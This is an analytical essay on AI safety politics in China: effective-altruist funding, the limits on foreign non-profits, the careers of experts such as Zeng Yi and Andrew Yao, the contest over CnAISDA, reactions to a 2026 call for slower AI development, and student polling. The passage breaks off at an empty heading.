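Effective altruists were wary of expanding quickly abroad. In 2018 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, advised them not to rush to translate their ideas into other languages, because a bad first impression would be hard to correct. He thought it safer to start with a few people who understood both the ideas and the country.

Some of the groups that followed in China were tiny. In September 2022 a student at New York University's Shanghai campus started an eight-week fellowship on effective altruism but left the movement's name out of the advertising. The fellowship had 12 participants in its last semester. About four of them pledged to give part of their income to charity, at least for a trial period, and one was seriously considering a career in AI safety.

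The fellowship ended after two semesters. The committee that approved student clubs was friendly, but the group's close ties to the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford raised concerns about foreign influence. The university also pressed the group to merge with an existing club. Some fellows wanted to continue, but the organiser advised them not to, partly out of fear that they would be misunderstood in a politically sensitive setting. NYU Shanghai is much more international than most Chinese universities, so a group elsewhere in China might have had even more trouble.

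The fullest descriptions of the AI safety field in China at that time are two posts on the forum LessWrong. In April 2023, someone living in China published *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* under the name Lao Mein. Lao Mein had looked through the Chinese forums on AI safety and effective altruism and found mostly expatriates and people outside China, who wrote in English and repeated Western ideas. Lao Mein saw no field after more than five years of attempts to build one. Lao Mein named one significant group, Anyuan (安远), and mentioned another that did technical research, whose founder was paying for everything personally and couldn't work out how to get money from Western non-profits.

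A month later, in *AI Safety in China*, Lao Mein guessed that 10 to 20 people in the country had jobs in AI safety, with fewer than ten working on technical alignment. Lao Mein called effective altruism a "toxic brand" in China, where many people distrust anyone who claims to be altruistic. Chinese engineers didn't find AI safety itself strange. Colleagues said it sounded interesting and that they would consider changing jobs if it paid well, then went back to work. Lao Mein therefore wanted donors to drop the talk of altruism and overpay good researchers.

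Readers disagreed with much of this. One complained that the first post offered almost no evidence. Another, who had left China in 2015, knew many young Chinese people who wanted to do good in the world. A reader who had done business in China thought its leaders would listen to a technical argument about risk. In reply to the second post, one reader blamed the language barrier for the lack of activity, and another pointed out that well-known Chinese figures had just signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction.

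Lao Mein's numbers are one person's guess, and the claims about what Chinese people think of altruism are sweeping. The story of the unfunded founder is more useful because it is a specific case that directly supports the explanation. Someone in China wanted to do this research, and the effective-altruist movement didn't fund it. Lao Mein couldn't explain why Chinese effective altruists hadn't funded it either, and suspected that they and the founder were each waiting for the other to make contact.

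### What exists now

Lao Mein's description is out of date. China now has the CnAISDA network, senior scientists who sign statements on catastrophic risk, and university groups that publish on superintelligence. The count of 10 to 20 jobs would be hard to repeat, because many of these people work at universities and laboratories where AI safety is only part of what they do.

Anyuan, better known in English as Concordia AI, was already active when Lao Mein first posted. It is a social enterprise (a business with a social purpose) in Beijing, founded by Brian Tse. Chinese law has no separate registration for social enterprises, so they usually register as companies or non-profits. Concordia AI has published reports on the state of AI safety in China and, in 2025, a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced models, written with the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. It does research,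 gives advice and brings people together, but it doesn't campaign against companies or ministries.

Donors' announcements don't establish whether effective-altruist money helped to build Concordia AI, China's best-known AI safety group. Coefficient Giving doesn't name the group among the grantees in its two 2026 updates, but those mention only a handful of organisations, and Coefficient Giving made more than 200 technical safety grants in 2025 alone. It also makes grants that it doesn't publish, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a forum post comparing donors. If effective-altruist money did help to build Concordia AI, such money is less absent from China than the explanation assumes, and the group still hasn't started a feud with AI harms critics.

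Some effective-altruist money supports conversations with Chinese experts. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* reports that Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, has helped fund discussions between the United States and China on AI and arms control. Such discussions can bring Chinese scientists to a meeting without creating permanent jobs in China.

Chinese risk advocates have multiplied without a Chinese equivalent of Open Philanthropy, which suggests that they don't need one to exist. But most of those we know about already had careers in universities or state-linked institutes, so they didn't need a donor to hire them. In America, effective-altruist donors helped create a profession of people who work full-time on catastrophic risk, with its own training programmes and employers. That profession is much less developed in China.

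### Who would pay the critics?

Funding risk advocates would not be enough to create a public rivalry, because someone also has to attack them. In America, foundations funded the people who did, so it also matters whether Ford or MacArthur could pay for the same work in China.

Ford has more experience in China than almost any other American foundation. It opened its Beijing office in 1988, and from the 1990s supported the country's young non-profit sector, legal reform and public interest law, according to the Ford Foundation. It also paid for research on migration from the countryside. This experience would make Ford an especially suitable funder for a Chinese harms critic, since much of the critic's work would involve lawyers, non-profits and migrant workers.

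The Ford Foundation is still in China. China Development Brief's *Our Registration Story* records that the foundation registered its office with the Beijing police on 30 June 2017, six months after the law on foreign non-profits took effect. But public interest law is no longer among its listed priorities. The foundation's *China in the World* lists relations between China and the United States, the effects of Chinese development projects abroad, and support for philanthropy and impact investing, which seeks a social benefit as well as a profit. The foundation doesn't explain there whether Chinese restrictions caused the change.

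Other American donors have also found subjects they can work on in China. The Rockefeller Brothers Fund, which has an office in Beijing, concentrates on pollution, climate change and sustainable development. Give2Asia, a San Francisco organisation that passes on other donors' money, has had a Chinese office since June 2017. Its *Granting to China* (2026) tells donors that the organisation's registration allows grants on a wide range of issues nationwide.

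An American foundation could probably use a route like this to pay a Chinese university for research on how older people fall for AI-generated scams. It would have much more trouble funding a Chinese group like DAIR, which criticises powerful institutions by name. Chinese law bars foreign non-profits from funding political activities, and a cautious Chinese partner would probably avoid work that officials might consider political.

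Politicians in Washington also make grants to China riskier. In October 2025 Senator Grassley (2025) wrote to the Ford Foundation's president about reports that the foundation had given nearly $10 million to Chinese government bodies between 2020 and 2024. He asked whether the reports were true and, if so, how the grants fitted Ford's status as a charity. Chinese officials are most comfortable when an American foundation works with state institutions, but those grants are the most likely to get it into trouble at home.

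None of Humanity AI's first grants mentions work in China. This may have nothing to do with Chinese law, since the initiative is mainly about AI in American life. Either way, a Chinese harms critic has little prospect of money from the donors who support DAIR.

### If the money had come

Lao Mein thought that a competent graduate with machine-learning skills could be hired in China for about $30,000 a year. If an effective-altruist donor had sent China $250,000 in 2023, the size of the first grant to MATS, it would have paid for eight such graduates for a year. That would have almost doubled the number of people Lao Mein believed were working on technical alignment in the country, and a few more grants of that size could have created a small profession.

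This is the best argument for the explanation. American donors were spending hundreds of times as much by then, and a tiny fraction of that money would have made a large difference in China.

But the researchers produced by the grants wouldn't necessarily have formed a camp. Lao Mein found that Chinese researchers disliked the movement's preference for people who promised never to work on making AI more capable. Many of those eight graduates would probably have moved between safety jobs and ordinary AI companies, or joined a university. They would have had colleagues outside the movement and less reason to see themselves as a separate group.

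The policy fellowships are even harder to imagine in China. A Chinese version of Horizon would have to use foreign money to place young AI experts in the offices of the State Council or the National People's Congress, and no ministry would probably allow that. In the United States, these fellowships gave critics one of their strongest complaints, that donors were buying influence over the government. More money for research in China would not have given Chinese critics the same complaint.

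Harms critics would still have had no comparable funding. Some might have resented the new institutes, and a law professor like Liu Yanhong doesn't need a grant to write an angry article. But few people would have had the time to keep the argument going afterward.

A large American grant to a Chinese institute would most likely have started a quarrel about patriotism, in which harms critics might have played no part. The Zhihu users who disliked "AI 2027" suspected that it served American policy. They would have had a much stronger case against a Beijing institute that took money from a Silicon Valley billionaire and advised China to be careful with AI.

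### A separate cause?

If Chinese law keeps the money out, the lack of money is another effect of the limits on independent organisations and not a separate explanation.

The dates fit this view fairly well. Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, which left it two years at most to build a field in China before the law on foreign non-profits took effect. At that time there was hardly a field to support even in America. By the time Open Philanthropy was giving away hundreds of millions of dollars, the law had been in force for years.

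The law also keeps funders from moving quickly. Coefficient Giving recently approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to start an institute, 12 days after first speaking with him. In China, the 15 days' notice for a temporary activity would alone take longer.

But the law doesn't explain everything. Give2Asia's office shows that foreign money can enter legally, and research on the technical reliability of AI should be easier to approve than most subjects. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, with a deadline in January 2026, was open to applicants from any country, although grants to charities outside the United States might need extra checks. According to Lao Mein's post, the unfunded founder was struggling with Western application procedures, not with the Beijing police. Effective altruists had also chosen to move slowly, and the fellowship in Shanghai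 stopped partly because its organiser thought it unwise to continue.

This account also leaves out Chinese donors. China has many technology billionaires, and the rules on foreign money don't apply to gifts they make at home, but none is known to have funded work on AI risk as Moskovitz and Tuna did. Perhaps they don't believe that AI could escape control, or perhaps they think the state should deal with that risk. The party-state also acted against Ant Group and Alibaba when it decided that technology companies had too much power, which may have discouraged some billionaires from paying for independent advice on national policy.

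Harms critics lack money mostly because of the limits on organisations, since officials would object to much of what the money would pay for. For risk advocates, the lack of money is partly a separate cause, because donors could have funded more technical research within the rules and seem not to have tried very hard. A Chinese billionaire could still fund it. The money would most likely go to a university or a state-linked institute, where the new researchers would have the same employer as the people who study discrimination and fraud.

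## Do careers in state-linked institutes discourage a feud?

Researchers who share an employer with their opponents have a reason to disagree politely. In China that employer is usually a state-linked institute, meaning a university centre, laboratory or think tank that depends on the party-state for money, appointments or standing. According to this explanation, an AI expert who mocks a colleague's subject may offend someone who later decides on a grant application or committee appointment. Ambitious experts therefore work on both present harms and catastrophic risks, and keep quiet if they think either is a waste of time.

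The best-known Chinese experts do tend to cover both subjects. It is much harder to show that fear for their careers is the reason.

### How an expert gains standing

Election to the Chinese Academy of Sciences or the Chinese Academy of Engineering is the greatest prize a scientist can win in China. *Social Ties and Favoritism in Chinese Science*, a study of these elections, found that coming from the same hometown as a member of the selection committee raised a candidate's chance of winning by 39%. The whole advantage arose at the stage when the committee meets in person. Winners with such ties were half as likely as other winners to have published a high-impact paper. Membership makes a scientist more likely to get a top university post, and the scientist's institution receives about $9.5 million more a year. *Gender-specific favoritism in science* (Bao and Huang, 2024) found that sharing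 a college or an employer with the electors can also help, and helps men more than women.

If the goodwill of a few senior people matters this much, a candidate would be foolish to make enemies among them. But neither study tests whether a public quarrel loses a candidate votes. The academies also elect only scientists and engineers, so a law professor who writes about discrimination has no chance of being elected. The hope of election could restrain computer scientists who warn of catastrophe, but not many of their likely critics.

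Grants for AI safety research were scarce until recently. Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024) reported that, as of January 2024, the state had yet to make a major investment in AI safety, although it had just announced a grant programme for the safety and evaluation of generative AI. Fu Jie, a visiting scholar in Hong Kong who studied the inner workings of AI models, spent less than 30% of his time on safety, partly because he couldn't find funding. He said that researchers needed to know such work "won't hold their careers back". Fu was particularly disappointed with industry, and the article doesn't report him blaming people who study privacy or discrimination.

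Committee seats and senior posts depend more directly on the party-state. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) write in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that ministries appoint expert committees and university presidents are generally Party officials, which keeps research in line with national goals.

Some invitations abroad also require a government's approval. Twenty-nine countries each nominated a member of the advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a review of the scientific evidence. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sat on the panel for the previous edition.

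Other invitations come from foreign colleagues. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell in 2023. The group has met in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Singer and colleagues argue that international meetings and statements helped make catastrophic risk a legitimate subject for Chinese policy. Experts who gain standing abroad can therefore use it in China.

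It is less clear how experts lose their standing. The known punishments are for criticising the state, as Xu Zhangrun and Lao Dongyan did. No Chinese AI expert is known to have lost a grant, title or seat for attacking another researcher's priorities, and Liu Yanhong made such an attack with state funding.

### Experts who cover both subjects

Zeng Yi would have trouble joining either American camp. In 2019 he led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles, which call on developers to reduce discrimination and which also encourage research on the risks of superintelligence. His author's note to *Promoting Global AI Safety and Governance Capacity-building through International Cooperation* (Zeng, 2024) lists him as director of both a centre for AI ethics and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. SCAI's *Yi ZENG* (2025), a conference biography, adds a laboratory for "superalignment",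 or research on keeping smarter-than-human AI aligned with human values. He has advised UNESCO and the World Health Organization on ethics, and China Daily (2025) names him as co-chair of the World Internet Conference's AI committee.

Zeng has also signed the 2023 pause letter and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American group that warns of the same risk, quotes him telling the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction in the short term as well as the long term.

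Zeng has an ethics centre concerned with present harms and a laboratory concerned with extinction risk, so if he dismissed either concern he would be disparaging part of his own work. For him, a dispute between the two would partly be about how to divide his time. The Beijing institute's remit also combines the two subjects. Beijing Normal University, one of its partners, says the institute deals with "both potential and pressing issues" in safety, ethics and governance.

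Xue Lan is a policy scholar who advises the State Council and runs Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. He chaired the committee that published the 2021 Ethical Norms, which cover both fairness and human control. He then co-wrote "Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress", a 2024 article in Science that warns of an irreversible loss of control over AI. An adviser like Xue is useful to officials with different worries, and he would probably be less useful if they saw him as an advocate for only one concern.

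Zhang Bo, who helped found AI research at Tsinghua in 1978, is best known for warning about systems that already exist. Before ChatGPT's release, he called their flaws an immediate worry, citing biased algorithms and deepfake fraud. Logogram reports that he said in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines with only rudimentary intelligence. He has also warned that people will lose control of machines that become more intelligent than humans. He believes both dangers come from building systems that nobody can properly explain or control.

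He is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells protection for AI systems, and Logogram notes that this gives him some incentive to emphasise danger. But it gives him no particular reason to be polite about other people's subjects, since a company can sell deepfake detection software even if its chief scientist mocks concerns about superintelligence.

Four other prominent experts fit the pattern less neatly:

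- Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, speaks mostly about catastrophe. In July 2026 he named three main risks, which were misuse, loss of control and "cognitive erosion", according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026).
- Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads a security centre at Tsinghua. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that she spoke in Paris about the safety of today's applications as well as future risks.
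- Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory, signed the pause letter. He also worries about slow damage from poor AI-generated text, which he compares to pollution from fertiliser.
- Zhou Bowen directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. His "AI-45° Law" holds that safety should improve as fast as capability, and his laboratory does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities.

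These experts address fewer of the harms critics' concerns than their jobs suggest. They discuss bias, privacy and deepfakes, but in these accounts they say little about delivery riders or police surveillance, where a critic would have to blame a powerful company or the state. They can add "fairness" to a list of principles without offending anyone. Their careers therefore show that a Chinese expert can easily work on both ethics and catastrophic risk, but not what would happen if someone like Lao Dongyan had to share a budget with Zeng's superalignment laboratory.

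None of these accounts describes one of the seven attacking a Chinese colleague's priorities, though Fu Ying challenged Yoshua Bengio in the South China Morning Post in February 2025. Bengio had warned that releasing powerful models for anyone to use and modify could lead to catastrophe, and Fu replied that openness makes problems easier to find. She risked little at home because she was contradicting a foreigner and defending an approach that many Chinese companies use.

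### Warning of extinction without losing a post

State careers don't seem to make experts timid in general. Several experts with such careers make alarming statements about AI, even while the government is trying to spread it through the economy. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Yao compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than people, and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

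In October 2025 Yao signed a statement, publicised by the Future of Life Institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Zhang Ya-Qin also signed it, according to Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*. *Individual Signatories*, from Global Call for AI Red Lines, lists Jie Tang, founder of the Chinese AI company Z.ai, and Brian Tse of Concordia AI among the first supporters of another international appeal.

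At the end of April 2026, Zeng and Xue spoke alongside Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute at an event on existential risk that Senator Bernie Sanders held on Capitol Hill. Xue's own institute then publicised the event in *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (Tsinghua University, 2026). The speakers agreed that uncontrollable AI was a plausible outcome and that existing assessments might underestimate the danger.

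Signing public calls to restrict AI development does not seem to have hurt Zeng's or Yao's career. Zeng signed the pause letter in March 2023, and Beijing's government put him in charge of its new institute the following year. Yao signed the call for a prohibition, and nine months later he gave the opening remarks at an event of China's official AI safety network.

Their seniority may protect them. Yao has won the Turing Award and received a public letter of praise from Xi Jinping, and a junior researcher might be more careful. Their warnings also resemble what the leadership says. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) recount in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that after Xi's speech on AI in July 2026, a leading safety researcher joked that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me".

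But Yao and Zeng went further than official policy when they supported a prohibition and a pause. If they can ask the world to stop building the most advanced AI, they could presumably also say that China spends too much time on biased algorithms. Perhaps they don't believe that, or perhaps they find it easier to oppose a whole line of research, most of it in American companies, than to belittle someone they will see at the next committee meeting.

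### The contest to become China's institute

Chinese experts and institutions do compete with each other, and in 2024 several institutions wanted to be China's AI safety institute. Britain and the United States had announced the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced AI, at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. When other countries followed, China had no obvious counterpart to send to their meetings.

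Some of China's leading experts saw an opportunity. In June 2024 several Chinese speakers at BAAI's annual conference welcomed the idea of a national institute, and Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network". In July Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin publicly called for China to set up an institute. Foreign contacts were also telling China that it would need one even to be considered for the first meeting of a new international network that November, according to Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*

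Local governments set up AI safety bodies before the national government did. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* records that Shanghai established an AI safety laboratory on 8 July with the governance centre of Zhou's Shanghai AI Laboratory. Beijing established an institute on 3 September, with Zeng in charge. His deputy was Wei Kai of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank.

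Zeng's institute shortened its English name to "Beijing-AISI", using the standard abbreviation for a national AI safety institute, and in October it hosted a meeting with the British institute. Elmgren and Guest describe "internecine jockeying" over who would control AI safety in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, with the Beijing and Shanghai bodies both seeking promotion to national level. Sheehan was told that ministries competed too. An anonymous website also appeared under the name of a Chinese AI safety network.

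China was not a member of the international network when it met in San Francisco in November 2024, though some Chinese experts attended parts of the meeting. CnAISDA launched in Paris in February 2025 as an association of eight existing institutions. DigiChina noted in *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) that neither of the new local bodies was among them.

The bidders still became members of the association. Its members included Zeng's employer (the Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation), Wei's think tank and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, as well as BAAI, Tsinghua and Peking University. The association's website listed Zeng, Wei and Zhou among its leaders, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* The association's Chinese name translates exactly as the name of a network that Zeng had shown on a slide at the United Nations in September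 2024. Singer and colleagues explain the association's design as a way for the government to avoid picking winners.

The winners gained recognition but few resources. Months after the launch, AI Frontiers found that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff or budget. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission had confirmed that the government backed CnAISDA, and Sheehan was told that it comes under the commission. In July 2026, CnAISDA was still mainly receiving foreign guests and describing itself as representing China.

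Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* finds that Beijing still lacks a body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models, so the institutes could still compete for that bigger role. Graylin and colleagues say the Shanghai AI Laboratory builds the technical tests, while Tsinghua and Zeng's institute work out which risks to test for and what the standards should be. They see this as specialisation, though foreigners once saw it as duplication. But the Shanghai laboratory also develops its own models, so companies might well object if it became the official evaluator of theirs.

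Most accounts describe this as a contest over who would own the institute. Elmgren and Guest thought the rivals might also be manoeuvring over its goals, so some of them may have argued in private about which dangers should come first. The document that CnAISDA presented in Paris shows little sign of such an argument. It covers disinformation, terrorist misuse and existential risk, but doesn't mention discrimination or harm to workers. Nobody appears to have represented the harms critics in the contest.

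The contest also gave each bidder a reason to claim as many dangers as possible for its remit. A body that wanted to represent China on AI anquan would have gained little by calling half of the subject a distraction.

### Pressure, selection or conviction

The same experts might have covered both subjects without any pressure from the state. Lee Kai-Fu, a former head of Google China, used to talk mainly about deepfakes, bias and other social problems. In November 2023, a few months after he launched an AI start-up, he proposed that at least one-fifth of AI researchers should work on safety. Lee combined the subjects without a post in a state-linked institute, although any Chinese technology company has reason to stay on good terms with officials. People outside China combine them too, as Roytburg and Miller's count of authors showed.

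In 2015, three years before BAAI existed, Huang wrote about machines that might surpass the human brain, so he didn't acquire the interest to suit his post there. He was hopeful about such machines then, though he admitted they might turn out to be devils. Zeng had signed both of the famous 2023 statements before he became head of the Beijing institute. These cases suggest officials promoted people who already held such views. They don't rule out pressure, because both men had jobs at state institutions long before these promotions.

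Selection could explain these experts' manners as well as their interests. A ministry that needs someone to speak for China will probably pass over a scholar known for insulting colleagues. Senior experts would then be polite mainly because officials prefer polite people, even if nobody warned them to behave. To distinguish selection from pressure, we would need to know whom officials considered and rejected, or whether experts became milder after they were appointed. Nobody seems to have studied either.

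I think selection and conviction are more likely explanations than fear for the seven experts, since several of them take positions that a frightened person would avoid. Pressure may matter more for mid-career people, who still need votes, grants and references. It should matter least for scholars with no hope of a national committee seat. They are far more numerous, and under this explanation they have little reason to stay out of a feud.

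### Why Western professors feud anyway

A public salary doesn't prevent a feud. Emily Bender, one of the most prominent American harms critics, is a professor at the University of Washington, a state university. Bengio, who signed the pause letter, works at the publicly funded Université de Montréal.

But Bender and Bengio don't depend on the same people. The camps have separate funders and conferences, so a harms critic who offends the Center for AI Safety can still find money and an audience, and may become better known because of the quarrel. In China, most of the grants, titles and posts that either side could want ultimately come from the party-state. The explanation is therefore stronger if it relies on this concentration of patronage rather than on public funding itself.

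Even so, the patrons in China compete with each other. A city or ministry could have given harms critics a protector inside the state by sponsoring an institute for the victims of AI and encouraging its staff to complain about the attention going to superintelligence. But the patrons all seem to have wanted the same kind of institute.

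## Is China arguing about something else?

Limits on organisations, the state's agenda, a lack of donors and shared employers could each prevent a quarrel between AI harms critics and AI risk advocates. But the disagreement behind such a quarrel may not exist in China. People there could be busy with a different dispute, see someone else as their opponent, or feel too hopeful or too powerless about AI to join either side.

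### Control against speed

Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, writes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) that Chinese officials, researchers and companies do argue about the pace of AI, but on different terms from Americans. Lee describes the American debate as one between safety and speed, about how fast the most advanced models should improve when nobody can fully test or secure them. In China, Lee sees a tension between control and speed. The Party wants people and businesses to adopt AI quickly, but fears that AI will weaken its command of information, data and social order.

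Lee places the Ministry of State Security and the Cyberspace Administration on the side of control. The National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which carry out the "AI+" policy, are on the side of speed. Local officials mostly push for speed too, because they gain from new computing centres and high adoption figures.

Suppose a city wants an AI agent to answer residents' questions. The planners want it running by the end of the year so that it counts towards their target, while the internet regulator wants proof that it won't give a forbidden answer about the Party.

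Lee admits that the two sides overlap. The industry ministry helped issue the rules on labelling AI-generated content, the Cyberspace Administration supervises the committee behind the national safety framework, and all four bodies answer to the same Party leadership. CnAISDA further complicates the division because it deals with catastrophic risk but reportedly comes under the planning commission.

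The evidence for an actual debate is also weak, and "tension" describes the situation better. Lee mostly infers the sides from what each ministry is responsible for, and doesn't cite one ministry criticising another. Lee's main evidence is Chen Yixin's essay on the dangers of AI. But by Lee's own reading, Chen thinks political security allows development to continue, so he wants both.

Neither American camp fits this scheme well. No ministry on either side speaks mainly for delivery riders, and none wants to slow AI down. Lee does find a smaller community that worries about catastrophic risk. It includes the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose risk framework sets "yellow lines" and "red lines" for dangerous abilities, and academics who sign international statements. Lee also mentions the Ministry of Science and Technology, which helped issue trial rules for ethics reviews. Lee doesn't estimate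 the community's size, but judges that it has "far less institutional authority" than the security and industrial ministries. Lee also finds little sign in public military doctrine that the armed forces want restraint.

Companies give the community little help. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the first to sign the safety commitments AI developers made at the 2024 Seoul summit. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for extreme dangers but does not share the results. Lee argues that Chinese developers have a more pressing worry, because a politically sensitive answer from a model can put their business at risk now.

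The weakness of China's AI risk advocates could help explain why the country has no such feud. They include some famous scientists but have much less of the money and influence that American harms critics resented in American risk advocates.

A dispute about speed can coexist with other disputes, as it does in the United States, where the argument over speed is much louder than in China. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has accused OpenAI and Anthropic of wanting safety rules that would keep out competitors, yet harms critics and risk advocates still criticise each other. At most, a common opponent may make the two camps friendlier, as when the Future of Life Institute began to campaign alongside unions.

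Lee's account depends on the institutional explanations, especially the state's control of the agenda. A tension between ministries can be China's main argument about AI only because ministries make the decisions and outsiders can't force their own disputes onto the agenda.

### "Fearmongering"

China had a chance to take sides in an American argument about AI catastrophe on September 12, 2026, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress on the most advanced AI. He warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

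*AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国*, from the Chinese news site Guancha (2026), describes Amodei's plan in three steps. First, companies would accept safety tests by outsiders. Then the leading companies in democracies would agree on common standards. Finally, governments with different political systems would coordinate. Amodei wanted the democracies to slow down only as much as they could without losing their lead over China. He also wanted tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips and American models. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all supported some form of slowdown or oversight.

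On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. He was probably objecting to fear of China more than to fear of AI. By Yicai's account, he was answering a question about American companies that called China's AI a threat to the United States. The English wording sounds like the reply to the pause letter, but the Chinese phrase, which Yicai's *外交部：散播各种威胁叙事 只会干扰人工智能全球治理进程* (2026) records, means "spreading all kinds of threat narratives".

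The next day a reporter asked Guo about the calls for a slowdown and the risks of AI. This time he said that countries should quickly strengthen safeguards "to prevent it from getting out of control", according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026).

State media made the same distinction. The Global Times commentary *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026) accused Amodei of writing a Cold War script, but it also called safety risks, ethical problems and loss of control a real challenge for all of humanity. Its complaint was about the restrictions on China that came with the proposal.

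Hu Xijin (2026), a former editor of Global Times, was arguing in *阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* with people in China's technology circles who agree with Amodei and see slowing frontier AI as a way to protect humanity. Hu writes that he respects them and believes that Amodei does want to reduce the danger, but he thinks Amodei also means the slowdown to be a cage for Chinese AI. Hu doesn't dismiss the risks of AI. He says he knows several people who use or plan to use OpenClaw, an AI agent, and that nearly all of them keep it on a separate computer so that it can't steal their passwords.

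This is a rare public disagreement between Chinese people about a warning of catastrophe. It is polite, and it is about American power. Hu never says that his friends in technology neglect workers or fraud victims.

A longer attack came on 17 September from Li Yuhua (2026), in *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”*. Li goes through the American companies one at a time and asks what each would gain:

- Anthropic has invested heavily in safety, and would profit if its methods became the standard for everyone.
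- OpenAI would get more time to earn back its enormous spending on data centres.
- Musk's xAI would get a chance to catch up, while his company SpaceX went on selling computing power.

Li then compares the proposal to the Hongmen banquet, a feast in Chinese history where the guest risked assassination. Li argues that China would have to either join a slowdown under American rules or be blamed for refusing.

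Li's first argument is very close to what American harms critics say about these companies. Li also describes how the AI boom raises electricity bills and uses up land and water, but discusses this as an American problem. So Li is suspicious of both American motives and companies' motives, and directs both suspicions at the same people in California.

The most important difference from the Western feud may be that Hu and Li suspect foreigners, while Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender suspected people in their own country and field. Hu and Li can therefore voice their suspicions without offending Chinese risk advocates. Some Chinese experts went further and rejected both sides of the American argument. Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) reports their view that Americans who want to slow AI and those who don't are both trying to contain China. Anyone who believes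 this has little reason to use either side's arguments against a Chinese colleague.

The suspicion has some basis, since Amodei says openly that he wants to preserve the American lead. Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the obvious question for Beijing is what cooperation would look like if the United States wants help with safety while limiting China's access to computing power.

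But national suspicion can also start feuds at home. Someone could accuse Andrew Yao of helping Washington because he signed a call, publicised by an American group, for a ban on superintelligence. Hu could have made a similar accusation against his friends but chose not to. The national argument exists in the United States too, where President Trump called efforts to restrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would help only China. The American camps still kept arguing with each other.

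This account partly competes with the institutional explanations. Zhihu users suspected American motives in 2025 without any obvious prompting, and they would probably have done so even if China had independent campaign groups. State media then amplified the suspicion and made it safer to express. But the exchange over Amodei's essay came more than three years after the pause letter, so it can't explain why no feud had started before then.

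### What people tell pollsters

Perhaps Chinese people simply like AI. In a 2025 survey of 47 countries by the accounting firm KPMG, 69% of people in China said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% in the United States. The New York Times and Yaqiu Wang both cite these figures, but neither gives the sample sizes or the exact question.

The New York Times gives several reasons for the optimism. Most leading Chinese models are free, and people encounter AI in driverless taxis, hospital chatbots and shopping apps. Bai Guo, a professor at a Shanghai business school, says people notice how AI helps them, while unemployment and inequality still feel remote. Some parents let their children use AI toys because they trust the government to keep harmful ones off the market.

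In April 2024, two researchers affiliated with Peking University surveyed 518 of its students and 510 from Tsinghua, another elite university, through online forums that only current students can use.

| Statement or question | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80% | 7.5% |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85% | 6% |
| Large-scale AI development should pause worldwide for at least six months | 35% | 43% |
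| AI could threaten the existence of the human race | 17% | 64% |

Although the students were hopeful about AI, more than a third of them supported a pause, compared with between 51% and 61% in American polls on a similar question. Surveillance was their most common top worry about AI, with 27% of the first-place votes, and existential risk came second. But when they ranked possible causes of human extinction by likelihood, they put AI last, behind nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and natural disasters.

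These students are far from typical of China, and the survey is more than two years old. Still, both American concerns have supporters among them, including about 180 who thought AI could threaten humanity's existence. A few dozen committed people on each side could keep a feud going, and if the KPMG figures are roughly right, hundreds of millions of Chinese adults don't share the optimistic view.

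Optimism about AI is more likely to affect the audience. If a reporter in Shanghai writes about two groups of experts who disagree over which dangers of AI matter most, few readers may be worried enough to care which group is right.

### Can we trust the answers?

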